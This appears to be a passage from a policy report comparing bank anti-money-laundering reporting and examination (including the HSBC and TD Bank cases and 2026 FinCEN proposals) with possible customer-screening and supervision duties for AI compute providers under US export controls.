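A bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it suspects something the law already forbids, such as fraud, tax evasion or money laundering. Training a large AI model is usually lawful. If a compute provider told the government that a customer had rented 30,000 chips for three months, it would be reporting a quantity, as a bank does when it reports a large cash transaction. To file the equivalent of a SAR, the provider would have to suspect the customer of an offence.

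Existing law already gives a compute provider some grounds for suspicion. A customer might be hiding a Chinese parent company to get around the 2026 remote-access rule, attacking other people's computers, paying with a stolen card, or training a model for a foreign weapons program. If a future law required developers to declare large training runs, a provider could also treat usage that doesn't match the declaration as suspicious. Heim and colleagues imagine a customer who says it is training several small models and a provider that checks whether the customer's usage is consistent with that. This resembles the part of the SAR rule that covers transactions unusual for a particular customer. Without a declaration, the provider has much less to compare the usage with.

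### Suspicion and knowledge

Export law uses its own standard, "knowledge", for what a firm must act on. BIS defines it to include "an awareness of a high probability", and officials can infer that awareness if a firm ignored or deliberately avoided the facts.

A bank must act on weaker evidence than a compute provider must. Suppose a data centre in Portugal finds signs that its Dutch customer belongs to a group in Shenzhen, and puts the chance at one in five. A bank with similar doubts about the source of a customer's money would probably have to report them. The data centre could probably keep serving the customer, although BIS has never given a figure for "high probability".

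The consequences differ too. A bank that reports a customer can usually keep the account open, but an operator that knows a rental needs a licence must get one or stop the rental. It is reasonable to require stronger evidence before interrupting a business than before sending a confidential report. But the knowledge standard leaves a gap, because it doesn't require an operator with moderate doubts to tell anyone.

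Carelessness also matters more in banking, where "reason to suspect" is enough. An honest but inattentive data centre has a better defence because the export definition emphasises facts a firm deliberately ignored or avoided. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing the words "high probability", but the definition still has the old wording.

Published warning signs narrow this difference in practice. *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, by the compliance specialists Carlson and Huneke, notes that American anti-bribery law has used the same definition since 1988. In one bribery case, the evidence of "high probability" was that an investor knew corruption was pervasive in the country, knew that privatisations there were especially risky, had seen press reports about his partner, and had put shell companies between himself and that partner. A data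 centre operator who had read about a customer's links to China and then asked it to rent through a reseller would be in a similar position. Carlson and Huneke expect BIS to treat its published warning signs as the same kind of evidence, so that an exporter who sees one must investigate until it knows nothing is wrong. They advise companies on such matters, which gives them some interest in stressing the danger. Huneke's law firm, Hughes Hubbard, also saw BIS's statements of May 2025 as groundwork for this kind of enforcement.

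The facts a firm must know matter as much as how sure it must be of them. Under BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a supplier could need a licence to provide chips to a data centre that would train AI models for Chinese companies, but only if it knew that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same condition applied to changing the use of chips already at a data centre, and to Americans who helped with the training. Billing records don't show what a finished model is for. The 2026 remote-access rule depends mainly on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it gets, which an operator can at least investigate.

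### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of the providers. They sort the available information into five categories. The table shows what a provider can and cannot distinguish with each.

| Information | What it helps to show | What it leaves open | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details: name, card, internet address, device | Who claims to be renting, and whether accounts share details | Who is behind a front company or proxy | Yes, much of it easily |
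| Billing: type and number of chips, hours | The most computing the customer could have done | Whether it trained a model or ran one | Hardly at all |
| Cluster: power use, traffic between machines | Which machines work together, and probably whether they are training | What the model is for | Yes, but the work would probably run slower |
| Individual machines: how busy the chips and their memory are | A closer estimate of the operations performed | What data the model learned from | Yes, at a similar cost |
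| The work itself: code, data, settings | The model's design and training data | What the customer intends to do with it | Providers don't normally collect this |

Providers generally collect the first three kinds already, and some collect the fourth. Contracts and privacy rules normally keep them away from the fifth.

A large training run is recognisable because thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with each other in regular patterns, and send little to the outside internet. A model that is answering users' questions exchanges data with the outside constantly, and is usually busier when its users are awake. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it combines running a model with training it. The model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Running a finished model on a large private batch of documents can also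 be hard to tell from training, because it can involve very little outside traffic.

Power use is an imprecise measure of how much computing a customer has done. A busy chip uses far more electricity than an idle one, but its consumption is not proportional to the number of calculations. Power use can still help identify the kind of job.

Researchers have tested software that classifies computing jobs from signals like these. One program distinguished ten types of model with 95 percent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips at MIT. Programs that classify other high-performance computing jobs have done about as well, some using only power draw. Identifying an offender is harder than identifying a type of model, however. Heim and colleagues add that researchers generated most of the data themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, with more uniform software than real customers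 use. The jobs also weren't designed to fool the classifier. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

They therefore propose using classification to check customers' stated plans. A provider would first list the few chip configurations it sells that are large enough for frontier training, and record what known jobs look like on each. It would then verify the identity of anyone requesting one of these configurations, ask what they planned to run, and compare the answer with the signals from their job. If the two did not match, or the classification was inconclusive, the provider's staff would investigate. A customer who had declared a weather simulation could then explain why the job looked like training before anyone reported them.

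### Warning signs from BIS and from Egan and Heim

The May 2025 guidance contains eleven warning signs for companies that sell advanced chips or the servers containing them. They amount to the following:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the export controls began, or received far more afterwards.
- It has little or no presence online, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the others.
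- Its address is a home, although it has ordered far more chips than a person could use. Or the stated user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company.
- It shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US restricted list.
- The company due to receive the chips is a freight forwarder, bank or other business with no obvious use for them.
- The buyer is in a country to which such exports need a licence.
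- The seller cannot establish where the chips will go, or where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space.
- The customer rents out computing power and cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

Some of these signs are of no use to a provider whose customers log in remotely, since rented chips are never delivered to them. The signs that concern headquarters, restricted addresses and resale still apply well. The sign about buying history is much weaker. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, would have matched it, but so would xAI and the French developer Mistral, both founded the same year, so a match gives a seller a reason to ask questions but proves very little.

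BIS also recommends checking when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It advises sellers to get a signed certificate naming the end user and the intended use, and either to visit the data centre or to send an independent auditor. The guidance calls for extra scrutiny of data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking, 10 megawatts can power some 6,700 chips. The 2026 limit is about 758 H100s, which need only 1.1 megawatts, so a seller that relied on the older 10-megawatt threshold would overlook many data centres big enough to exceed the 2026 limit.

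Egan and Heim wrote their warning signs for firms that rent out compute. Their "high-risk" profile includes the academic ties and data flows that could catch an innocent start-up. It also covers customers on US sanctions or export lists, customers whose owners or board members have strong links to a country of concern, and requests for much more compute than today's leading models need. A confirmed match with a restricted party is strong evidence. Unusually large compute requests would come mostly from ambitious AI developers, so they would be more useful for finding out who is at the frontier than for finding criminals. The profile also includes countries on the Financial Action Task Force's high-risk list, which in August 2023 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Countries are listed for weak safeguards against illicit finance, which have little to do with their AI developers.

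Providers can get better signs by watching the customer over time. A contract might grow well beyond the project the customer described, or usage might look like training when the customer had said it would only run a finished model. An honest customer can change its plans, but it should be able to explain the change easily.

### How often a warning would be right

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if offenders are rare. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of offenders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The share of its flags that are right is

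0.9 × offenders ÷ (0.9 × offenders + 0.01 × others)

If a test flagged 90 percent of offenders and 1 percent of other customers, a bank with a million customers, 100 of them offenders, would flag 90 offenders and 9,999 innocent people. Fewer than 1 percent of its flags would be right. Among 500 very large compute customers, five of them offenders, the same test would on average flag 4.5 offenders and 4.95 others, so about 48 percent of the flags would be right.

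These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumed proportion of offenders, which is one in 10,000 at the bank and one in 100 among the compute customers. If offenders were as rare among the 500 compute customers as at the bank, the compute provider's flags would be just as unreliable. Nobody knows the real proportion, which may be fairly high among foreign customers who want chips they cannot legally import and close to zero among large American developers.

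Having few customers also helps because the test produces only nine or ten flags, so staff can investigate each one properly, for example by commissioning a report on the owners. A bank could not do that for 10,000 people. Staff need to investigate because a flag with a 48 percent chance of being right easily justifies suspicion but hardly amounts to "high probability". Suspending a customer before investigating could also be expensive. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, suspending one with 10,000 chips would idle $480,000 worth of computing a day.

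The advantage shrinks as the threshold falls. The next table assumes that each lower threshold brings in ten times as many customers but only twice as many offenders, since the offenders of most concern want a lot of compute.

| Customers above the threshold | Offenders | Offenders flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 48% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
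| 50,000 | 20 | 18 | 500 | 3% |

The test would probably also become less accurate. A small training run looks much like university research, and a provider can't justify spending as much time on a customer who pays less. If the test wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent customers instead of 1 percent, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 48 to 15 percent for the original 500 customers. A provider that faced heavy penalties for missing an offender might report every flagged customer anyway, as banks sometimes do.

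Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall either far below their threshold or well above it, which would let a regulator lower the threshold somewhat without covering many more customers. This was plausible in 2023, when the threshold they had in mind covered only a handful of models. It is much less likely at a threshold of 758 H100s, because universities, drug companies and ordinary software firms may all want to rent that many.

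### Finding a customer who uses several providers

Some offenders would not stand out at any one provider. Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act gives banks two ways to pool what they know.

Under section 314(a), an agency investigating terrorism or significant money laundering can ask FinCEN to send a suspect's name to thousands of financial firms. Each firm has two weeks to search its recent accounts and transactions, and replies only if it finds a match. The agency then needs a subpoena or similar order to get the records.

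Section 314(b) lets registered firms voluntarily share information with each other about possible money laundering or terrorist activity. FinCEN describes it as a safe harbor from civil liability, so a customer generally cannot sue a bank for telling another bank about its suspicions. In June 2026, FinCEN clarified that firms can also share information about suspected fraud, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026).

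Cloud companies are not financial institutions under these rules and would need a separate law. An equivalent of section 314(a) would help once BIS had a customer's name, because every provider could search its records for that customer and BIS could add up the rentals. An equivalent of section 314(b) would help if one provider was already suspicious. Neither would do much to detect a developer who trains a model to 6 × 10²⁵ operations with one provider and finishes it with another, because each provider would see an ordinary job below the 10²⁶ threshold.

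Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total. If the first provider's customer reached 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 54 days, that rate would have taken it to 10²⁶ in 90 days, and the provider could ask why it stopped. A customer could avoid suspicion by using fewer chips for longer, or by using both providers at once at half the speed at each.

Every provider could instead report its large customers to one agency, which would add up the totals, and this would be more dependable. The reporting threshold would have to be well below the legal limit. To catch a customer who divided 12 million TPP evenly among five operators, BIS would need reports on every customer renting at least 2.4 million TPP, or about 152 H100s, from a single operator. That threshold would cover many more lawful customers, but being reported would not imply wrongdoing. BIS would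 also have to change the 2026 rule, because a customer who splits a rental between unconnected operators may not be causing any violation under it.

Providers could instead compare their customer lists with one another. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict this, and recommend official guidance. They find some encouragement in an earlier statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two firms identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

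Commercial secrecy is a bigger problem here than in banking. Some cloud companies develop AI models themselves or have invested in firms that do, and the size of a rival's training run may reveal when its next model is coming. That favours sending the figures to a government agency. Under either arrangement, providers would have to match parent companies and beneficial owners as well as customers' names, because a developer could try to hide a large run by renting the computing power for each part through a different company.

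## Examination: how supervisors test a program, and who would test a cloud provider

A compute provider could write a policy requiring these checks without ever carrying them out. Banks are tempted to do the same, because a lawyer can draft a policy in a few weeks, but following it means paying for staff and software every year.

Suppose the car wash's bank promises in writing to review every alert within 30 days. Its software produces 900 alerts a month, but its only analyst can review 300. After a year, 7,200 alerts are waiting, possibly including the one about the Friday deposits. The written program has no obvious fault, so an examiner would discover the failure only by asking how old the alerts are.

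### What a bank's program must contain

Congress listed four parts of an AML program in 1992 and made programs compulsory in 2001, according to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule that also recounts the history. FinCEN later added customer due diligence for banks and some other firms, so bankers speak of five "pillars":

- Internal controls, meaning the policies, procedures and systems that keep the bank within the rules.
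- A compliance officer, a named person who runs the program from day to day.
- Training for staff, including the tellers who take in cash.
- Independent testing of the program.
- Ongoing due diligence on customers, including monitoring of their accounts.

FinCEN expects a bank's compliance officer to have real authority, independence and a sufficient budget. The people who test the compliance program can be outside auditors, an internal audit department or, at a small bank, employees who have no part in the work they are testing. Anyone who reports to the compliance officer is generally not independent enough to test the program.

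### How an examination works

Federal law requires the banking agencies to review a bank's AML program at each regular examination, which for most banks comes every 12 to 18 months. The largest banks have examiners working on site all year. The interagency manual sets out the steps of the review.

Examiners first decide what to focus on by reading the bank's own risk assessment, the findings of its last examination, and the cash reports and SARs it has filed. A village bank that lends to farmers it has known for decades may need little more than a basic review. At a bank that holds dollar accounts for forty foreign banks, examiners would spend much of their time on those accounts.

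Next, examiners read the latest independent audit and its supporting papers. They check whether the auditors tested enough and were independent, and whether managers fixed the problems the auditors found. If the audit was thorough, examiners can do less testing of their own.

Examiners then test a sample of records. They might pull the car wash's file and check whether the bank verified the owner's identity, whether anyone compared the deposits with the revenue of similar businesses, and why the analyst closed an alert without filing a SAR. Under the manual, examiners should concentrate on how the bank decides whether to file, and should not criticise a single failure to file unless it is significant or the bank acted in bad faith.

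If a share *p* of the files has a fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* files includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Examiners who review 60 files have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects one file in twenty, but only a 6 percent chance of finding one that affects one in a thousand. Sampling is therefore much more likely to expose a careless bank than a lone launderer.

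Examiners can do all this because the law gives them standing access to a bank's affairs. They need no warrant, subpoena or suspicion of wrongdoing, and they can read the bank's SARs. A bank can face a large penalty just for withholding information from a supervisor. Morrison Foerster reports that in July 2026 Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information about its dealings with Mossack Fonseca, the law firm whose files were leaked as the Panama Papers. The penalty did not cover any laundering.

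### From private criticism to prosecution

At the end, examiners discuss their conclusions with managers and write a confidential report, which goes to the board. The consequences depend on how bad the findings are.

| Step | What it means for the bank | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal comment | A suggestion from the examiner | No |
| Matter requiring attention | The board or managers must correct a stated problem | No |
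| Informal agreement | The board commits itself in writing to a list of corrections | No |
| Consent order | A binding order that the bank accepts without a hearing | Yes |
| Civil fine | A payment, often alongside a consent order | Yes |
| Prosecution | A guilty plea, a trial, or a deal to suspend the charges | Yes |

Supervisors have a lot of discretion over these steps, but Congress has limited it. If a bank fails to establish and maintain an AML program, or does not correct a problem with the program that its supervisor has already reported, the supervisor must issue a cease-and-desist order. Whether that duty applies depends on how supervisors classify their examiners' findings, which mattered a great deal at HSBC.

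### HSBC: findings without action

In July 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on HSBC's American bank, *U.S. Vulnerabilities to Money Laundering, Drugs, and Terrorist Financing*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had begun supervising it in July 2004. By 2010 OCC examiners had raised at least 83 AML matters requiring attention.

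HSBC's American bank gave Mexico its lowest risk rating until 2009, although American officials had long warned about drug money there. HSBC's Mexican affiliate shipped the bank about $7 billion in US banknotes in 2007 and 2008. At one point the bank had more than 17,000 alerts waiting for review. Yet for six years the OCC neither cited the bank for breaking the program rule nor took any enforcement action. It began a much broader examination only after learning that law enforcement agencies were investigating, and it issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2010.

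The subcommittee traced the delay largely to the OCC's practices. Examiners looked at one department at a time, so nobody had to judge the whole program. The OCC also treated a missing part of the program as a matter requiring attention, whereas other banking agencies would have recorded a violation of law. This kept the findings private and made it easier to avoid the mandatory order.

In December 2012, HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion. It admitted failing to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from its Mexican affiliate, and prosecutors said drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank. Prosecutors suspended the charges on condition that the bank reformed, and they charged no executives. More examiners would have done little to prevent this, since the existing ones had found many problems and their superiors had not acted on them.

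### TD Bank: a program that looked adequate on paper

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 and admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*. The bank had a qualified compliance officer and written policies, and parts of its program "appeared adequate on paper". But its monitoring software left out most cheques, several other types of transaction, and all domestic electronic payments through the clearing house that handles most wages and bills. From January 2018 to April 2024, the software missed 92 percent of the bank's transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion.

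An examiner who sampled only the bank's alerts could have found every one handled properly and still missed the transactions that the software did not screen, because those transactions could not produce alerts. To find them, an examiner has to sample from all transactions.

Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One launderer, Da Ying Sze, sometimes deposited over $1 million in cash in a day and gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank filed cash reports on these deposits, but more than 500 of the reports, covering over $400 million, did not name him as the person who brought in the money. Another network used five shell companies whose accounts had the same signatories. The bank filed no suspicious activity report on that network until law enforcement alerted it, 13 months after the accounts opened.

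Over eleven years, the OCC, FinCEN, the bank's internal auditors and outside consultants all raised concerns about its poor monitoring. In 2013 the bank paid $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious transactions linked to a Ponzi scheme, and the OCC told it to develop procedures for keeping its monitoring up to date. In 2018 the OCC judged the planning and delivery of the bank's AML technology insufficient. The bank made no substantive update to the monitoring system between 2014 and 2022.

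The reason was mostly money. Senior executives expected every budget, including the AML budget, to stay flat each year, which they called a "flat cost paradigm". According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), TD knowingly spent an order of magnitude less on AML than its peers. In 2016 the head of the investigations unit reported a shortage of more than a dozen full-time staff but recommended waiting before hiring any. This person later became the bank's compliance officer and listed flat costs as an accomplishment in annual self-assessments. The officer also lacked full control of the program, because the managers of AML technology and operations reported directly to a superior at the Canadian parent.

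FinCEN found failures in every pillar, including independent testing that missed material gaps. The auditors had caught some faults, such as an outdated list of high-risk countries in 2018, so even weak testing may have given the bank enough warning.

The penalties came to $3.1 billion across several agencies, according to Fortune's *Feds slap TD Bank with $3.1 billion in fines for money laundering* (2024). That is about 16 months of the American bank's profit at its 2023 rate, whereas the 2013 penalty equalled about six days' worth. TD also accepted an outside monitor and a cap of $434 billion on the total assets of its American banks, as Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reports. It needs the OCC's permission to open branches or offer new products there. The cap may affect managers more than the fine, because it limits the growth that the bank had saved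 on compliance to achieve.

Supervisors probably did more before 2024 than the public record shows, since most of their criticism is confidential. But whatever they did in private did not get the software fixed. Small public penalties have failed elsewhere too. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS's American brokerage $125 million for wilful violations, after an earlier penalty of $14.5 million.

### The 2026 proposals

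FinCEN now wants supervisors to spend less effort on small faults. The rule it proposed in April 2026 separates establishing a program from maintaining it. A bank establishes a program by designing one with all the required parts and updating the design as the bank's risks change. The bank maintains the program by carrying it out "in all material respects".

If a bank starts serving cryptocurrency exchanges but leaves them out of its risk assessment, it has failed to establish an adequate program, and supervisors could act as they do now. If the bank's policies cover the exchanges but its analysts sometimes review their alerts late, it has failed to maintain the program. FinCEN and the banking agencies could then take enforcement or "significant" supervisory action under the program rule only if the failure was "significant or systemic." The definition of supervisory action includes written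 findings that demand significant corrections, so the limit would affect some private criticism as well as fines.

The limit applies only to banks, although the rest of the rule covers ten other types of financial firm. It does not affect criminal liability, and it seems to leave supervisors free to act on breaches of other rules, such as a failure to file a SAR.

Under the April proposal, a banking agency would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action under authority FinCEN has delegated to it. The agency would have to consider FinCEN's views but would not have to follow them, and it could shorten the notice to deal with an unsafe practice. The Federal Reserve issued its own version in July. Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026) says it would apply to 858 institutions. According to WilmerHale's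 *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026), the Fed's version adopts the "significant or systemic" test but leaves out the consultation with FinCEN, and the Fed asks the public whether to add it.

Supporters of the change think supervisors have punished paperwork errors and rewarded defensive reporting. In a June letter (House Financial Services Committee, 2026), the Republican chairmen French Hill and Warren Davidson argued that enforcement emphasises process over outcomes and pushes banks to protect themselves from liability instead of looking for crime. The American Bankers Association strongly supports the change. ICBA (2026), which represents community banks, wants the final rule to say that an effective program need not be perfect. The test is also closer to past practice than it sounds. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026), a law-firm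 blog post, reports that FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the bureau acted on "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures".

Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the Federal Reserve's proposal, objected that the standard is new and undefined. In his *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs* (2026), he worried about how it would affect the board's ability to confirm that banks follow the rule. Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, fears that the standard would protect a bank whose program is well written but doesn't work. It wants "significant" to include a failure in a single high-risk line of business, such as private banking, even if everything else works.

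The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, argues in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) that a capable adversary needs only one gap at one bank. It cites a Chinese network that allegedly moved $92 million through North Carolina branches of three large banks whose programs were otherwise sound. It also objects to FinCEN's instruction that examiners not substitute their own judgement for the bank's, because examiners may spot a new method before any bank's procedures cover it.

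TD Bank would probably gain nothing from the new test, because FinCEN's examples of a serious failure include ignored warnings and monitoring systems that miss "material volumes or types of transactions". HSBC is a harder case. FinCEN says it does not want regulators to second-guess a bank's "reasonable" conclusions about its risks, so examiners who thought HSBC's low rating for Mexico was wrong would have had to show that it was unreasonable. The evidence existed, but supervisors had already avoided a confrontation for years, and this would have given them another reason to wait. A definition along the lines Transparency International suggests would remove much of that excuse.

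Opinion on the consultation divides differently. FDD broadly supports a larger role for FinCEN, which focuses mainly on financial crime, but says the agency reportedly lost 11 percent of its staff last year and should hire before taking on more work. CSBS, the organisation of state bank supervisors, would make consultation optional. The law firm Paul, Weiss thinks consultation could restrain the banking agencies, though a future FinCEN might be more aggressive. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* counts two AML enforcement actions that FinCEN concluded in 2025, against about 35 by other authorities, and suggests that banks could face more fines if FinCEN adds its own penalties once it sees every case.

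No final rule appears to exist as of early December 2026. In August the accounting firm BDO noted that FinCEN had set no target date, and in late October Morrison Foerster still described both sets of rules as proposals. FinCEN's proposal would give banks 12 months to prepare after a final rule. The law requiring an order against a bank that does not correct a reported failing would stay in force, so supervisors would have to reconcile it with the new test.

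### What an examiner could test at a compute provider

A compute regulator could use the banking procedure with few changes. Examiners could start with providers that have a few very large foreign customers, sell mainly through resellers, or have grown from nothing in a year. Megaspeed fit at least two of these descriptions. A university that rents spare chips to its own researchers could be a lower priority.

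TD's experience suggests sampling servers rather than customer files, because a sample of files would never reveal a customer who has no file. An examiner could pick 50 servers at random and ask which customer used each one last Tuesday, who owns that customer and how the provider knows. Many providers have so few large customers that examiners could check all of them, so they would not need to sample the rentals that matter most to export controls.

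A regulator could also test providers as Findley and colleagues tested company sellers. It could apply to rent 1,000 chips through a front company whose parent, two levels up, is in Shanghai, and see whether the provider finds the parent. Such tests would measure how often bad customers get through, which banks' records rarely show.

Every provider above a certain size should have a named compliance officer. At TD the officer did not control the monitoring technology. A compute provider's officer should be able to delay a sale until the checks are complete. Sales staff will resist this most when the customer is large. A neocloud with twelve employees could share an officer with other small firms, if the officer has enough time for each.

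The "significant or systemic" test would work badly for cloud providers. A provider that checks 39 of its 40 large customers correctly has made one isolated mistake. If the fortieth is a Chinese developer with 20,000 chips, that mistake could account for most of the illegal computing in the region. A compute rule should measure failures by the amount of computing involved rather than the number of files.

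Sanctions on cloud providers could also rise in steps, from a private finding with a deadline to a public order, a fine and finally the loss of chip supplies. BIS's best-known tool, the Entity List, would be a harsh penalty for sloppy record keeping. A ban on new chip deliveries until the provider corrects the fault would be closer to TD's asset cap. Existing customers could keep working, and a provider that wants to expand would have a strong reason to cooperate.

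### Whether BIS could do the job

BIS has never supervised an industry the way the OCC supervises banks. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 staff to cover all controlled exports, from machine tools to chips, and only about a dozen officers posted abroad to check on them. The OCC alone had about 3,500 staff, although they examine loans, capital and much else besides money laundering. Congress raised BIS's budget by more than a fifth for the 2026 fiscal year, but the bureau still depends on Congress for its funding each year. The OCC charges fees to the banks it supervises, so its budget can grow with the industry.

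The number of examiners needed might be manageable. Suppose a rule covers 200 compute providers and an examination takes four people six weeks. Examining every provider each year would take 4,800 working weeks, or about 110 examiners working 44 weeks each. If BIS examined the 30 riskiest providers every year and the others every third year, it would need about 47 examiners. Finding people who understand both shell companies and computer clusters would be harder than paying them, because the providers want to hire the same people.

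BIS's powers are a larger problem. It can subpoena records, require firms to keep and produce export documents, and impose heavy penalties. Its officers abroad also carry out end-use checks, visiting buyers to see whether goods arrived and who is using them. These visits generally need the host government's consent and are prompted by a particular shipment. They are not designed to test whether a data centre in Portugal checks its customers properly over time.

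BIS can get some of the missing access by making it a condition of a licence. Under a programme it created in 2024, approved foreign data centres could receive chips without separate licences if they accepted on-site reviews and reporting. Like the remote-access rule's threat of export restrictions, this gives BIS little leverage over an operator that needs no more chips. Data centres in the United States need no export licence, so Congress would have to require them to admit examiners. The audits in the 2024 cloud proposal would have partly served this purpose.

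Such a law should also say what examiners may not see. While a bank examiner sees customers' financial records, an examiner of a cloud provider needs ownership records, bills and measurements of how the machines were working, but not the customer's code, data or finished model. Keeping the code, data and model off limits would make the law easier to pass and reduce the damage if someone stole the examiners' files.

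### Money transmitters as a warning

Small financial firms get much weaker supervision than banks. A money transmitter sends money for customers, often from a counter in a corner shop. The BSA requires it to have an AML program, but no federal banking agency supervises money transmitters, so FinCEN delegated the examinations to the IRS, the tax agency.

The IRS has never had nearly enough examiners. GAO reported in 2006 that the IRS had identified about 107,000 businesses that might be non-bank financial firms, and had examined about 3.5 percent of them in a year. At that rate, the average firm would be examined about once every 29 years. The IRS also has to refer most serious violations to FinCEN, because it cannot impose the larger penalties itself. In 2018 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration concluded that the IRS program had minimal impact on compliance.

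States fill some of the gap. Nearly all license money transmitters, and groups of states now examine the largest firms together so that each firm faces one examination instead of dozens. A small transmitter with a few agents gets less attention, and its bank may close its account rather than rely on so little supervision.

Small compute providers could end up in the same position if a law covered everyone but paid for only a few dozen examiners. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the law. An operator would need at least 758 H100s, costing roughly $23 million at an illustrative $30,000 each, to break the 2026 remote-access rule on its own. There cannot be many such firms, so a modest team could cover them. But thousands of web hosts can rent a server to a hacker, and examining them all would repeat the IRS's experience almost exactly. A regulator would do better to investigate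 only the hosts whose machines keep appearing in attacks.

### Private auditors

A government without enough examiners can require firms to hire accredited private auditors. BIS already recommends such auditors to chip sellers that do not inspect data centres themselves. An accreditation body could set auditors' qualifications, publish the tests they should carry out and expel those who do poor work.

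As with other gatekeepers, the auditor would depend on the client it is meant to check. New York's financial regulator has documented how this dependence can affect consultants who review banks for regulators but have the banks as clients. In 2014 it fined PricewaterhouseCoopers $25 million for removing criticism from a report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi's dealings with sanctioned countries, after the bank had pressed for changes. A year earlier it had fined Deloitte $10 million over its work at Standard Chartered.

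FinCEN's proposal would partly address this by barring an outside tester from also training the bank's staff or writing its procedures, since the tester would then be reviewing its own work. A similar rule for compute would exclude some obvious candidates, because the large accounting firms earn a lot by helping clients move to the big cloud companies' services. Even an auditor with no other business at the provider would have a reason to be lenient, because it would want to be hired again the next year.

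An experiment in India suggests that auditors report more truthfully when they are paid differently. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than the ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

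A compute regulator could copy the whole arrangement and pay for the fund with a levy on providers in proportion to their chips. It would still need its own examiners to repeat some of the audits. At the workload assumed earlier, repeating one in ten across 200 providers would take about 11 examiners, and BIS could probably find that many. Ownership is harder to measure than pollution, however, and two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer's headquarters has really moved from Shanghai to Singapore. The regulator would have to publish its own answers to such questions, so that a provider could not look for an auditor who would give the answer it wanted.

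## Whether bank due diligence reduces crime

Examiners test whether a bank runs its AML program properly. It is harder to find out whether well-run programs reduce crime, partly because officials disagree about what the programs are for. Ferwerda (2018) asked policy makers, practitioners and prosecutors in the European Union what AML policy is meant to achieve. Their answers included reducing laundering, fighting drug crime, confiscating criminals' assets, fighting tax evasion and complying with the FATF's 40 recommendations.

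### Four meanings of effectiveness

Someone who calls the system effective may mean any of four things:

- Compliance: banks and countries follow the rules.
- Information: banks' reports help investigators.
- Recovery: the authorities take money away from criminals.
- Less crime: people commit fewer of the crimes that produce dirty money.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. Suppose the car wash's bank verifies the owner, notices the Friday deposits and files a report on time, but nobody reads it. The bank has complied, but its report has had no effect. If an agent reads the report and it leads to the dealer's conviction, the information was useful, but the dealer may already have spent the money. Even if the police seize his house, another dealer may take over his customers within a week. But someone who can't find a way to spend $200,000 in small notes might never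 start dealing, which would reduce crime without producing a report or a seizure.

The American evidence is strongest that bank reports give investigators information, since most of the investigators GAO surveyed used them. In *Anti-Money Laundering: Opportunities for Improvement*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) conclude that the system is clearly better than having no AML rules, because police work would otherwise be slower and more expensive, though they think it falls far short of what it could achieve. Their comparison with having no rules rests largely on what the agencies that use the reports have said about them.

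### How much money criminals launder, and how much they lose

The most widely quoted estimate, that criminals launder 2 to 5 percent of world output each year, came from the International Monetary Fund in 1998. In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) tried to improve on it by pooling existing studies of criminals' earnings. UNODC put the proceeds of all crime at about 3.6 percent of world output. Criminals laundered about 2.7 percent of world output, or $1.6 trillion in 2009, according to the UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011). UNODC urged caution in using these figures.

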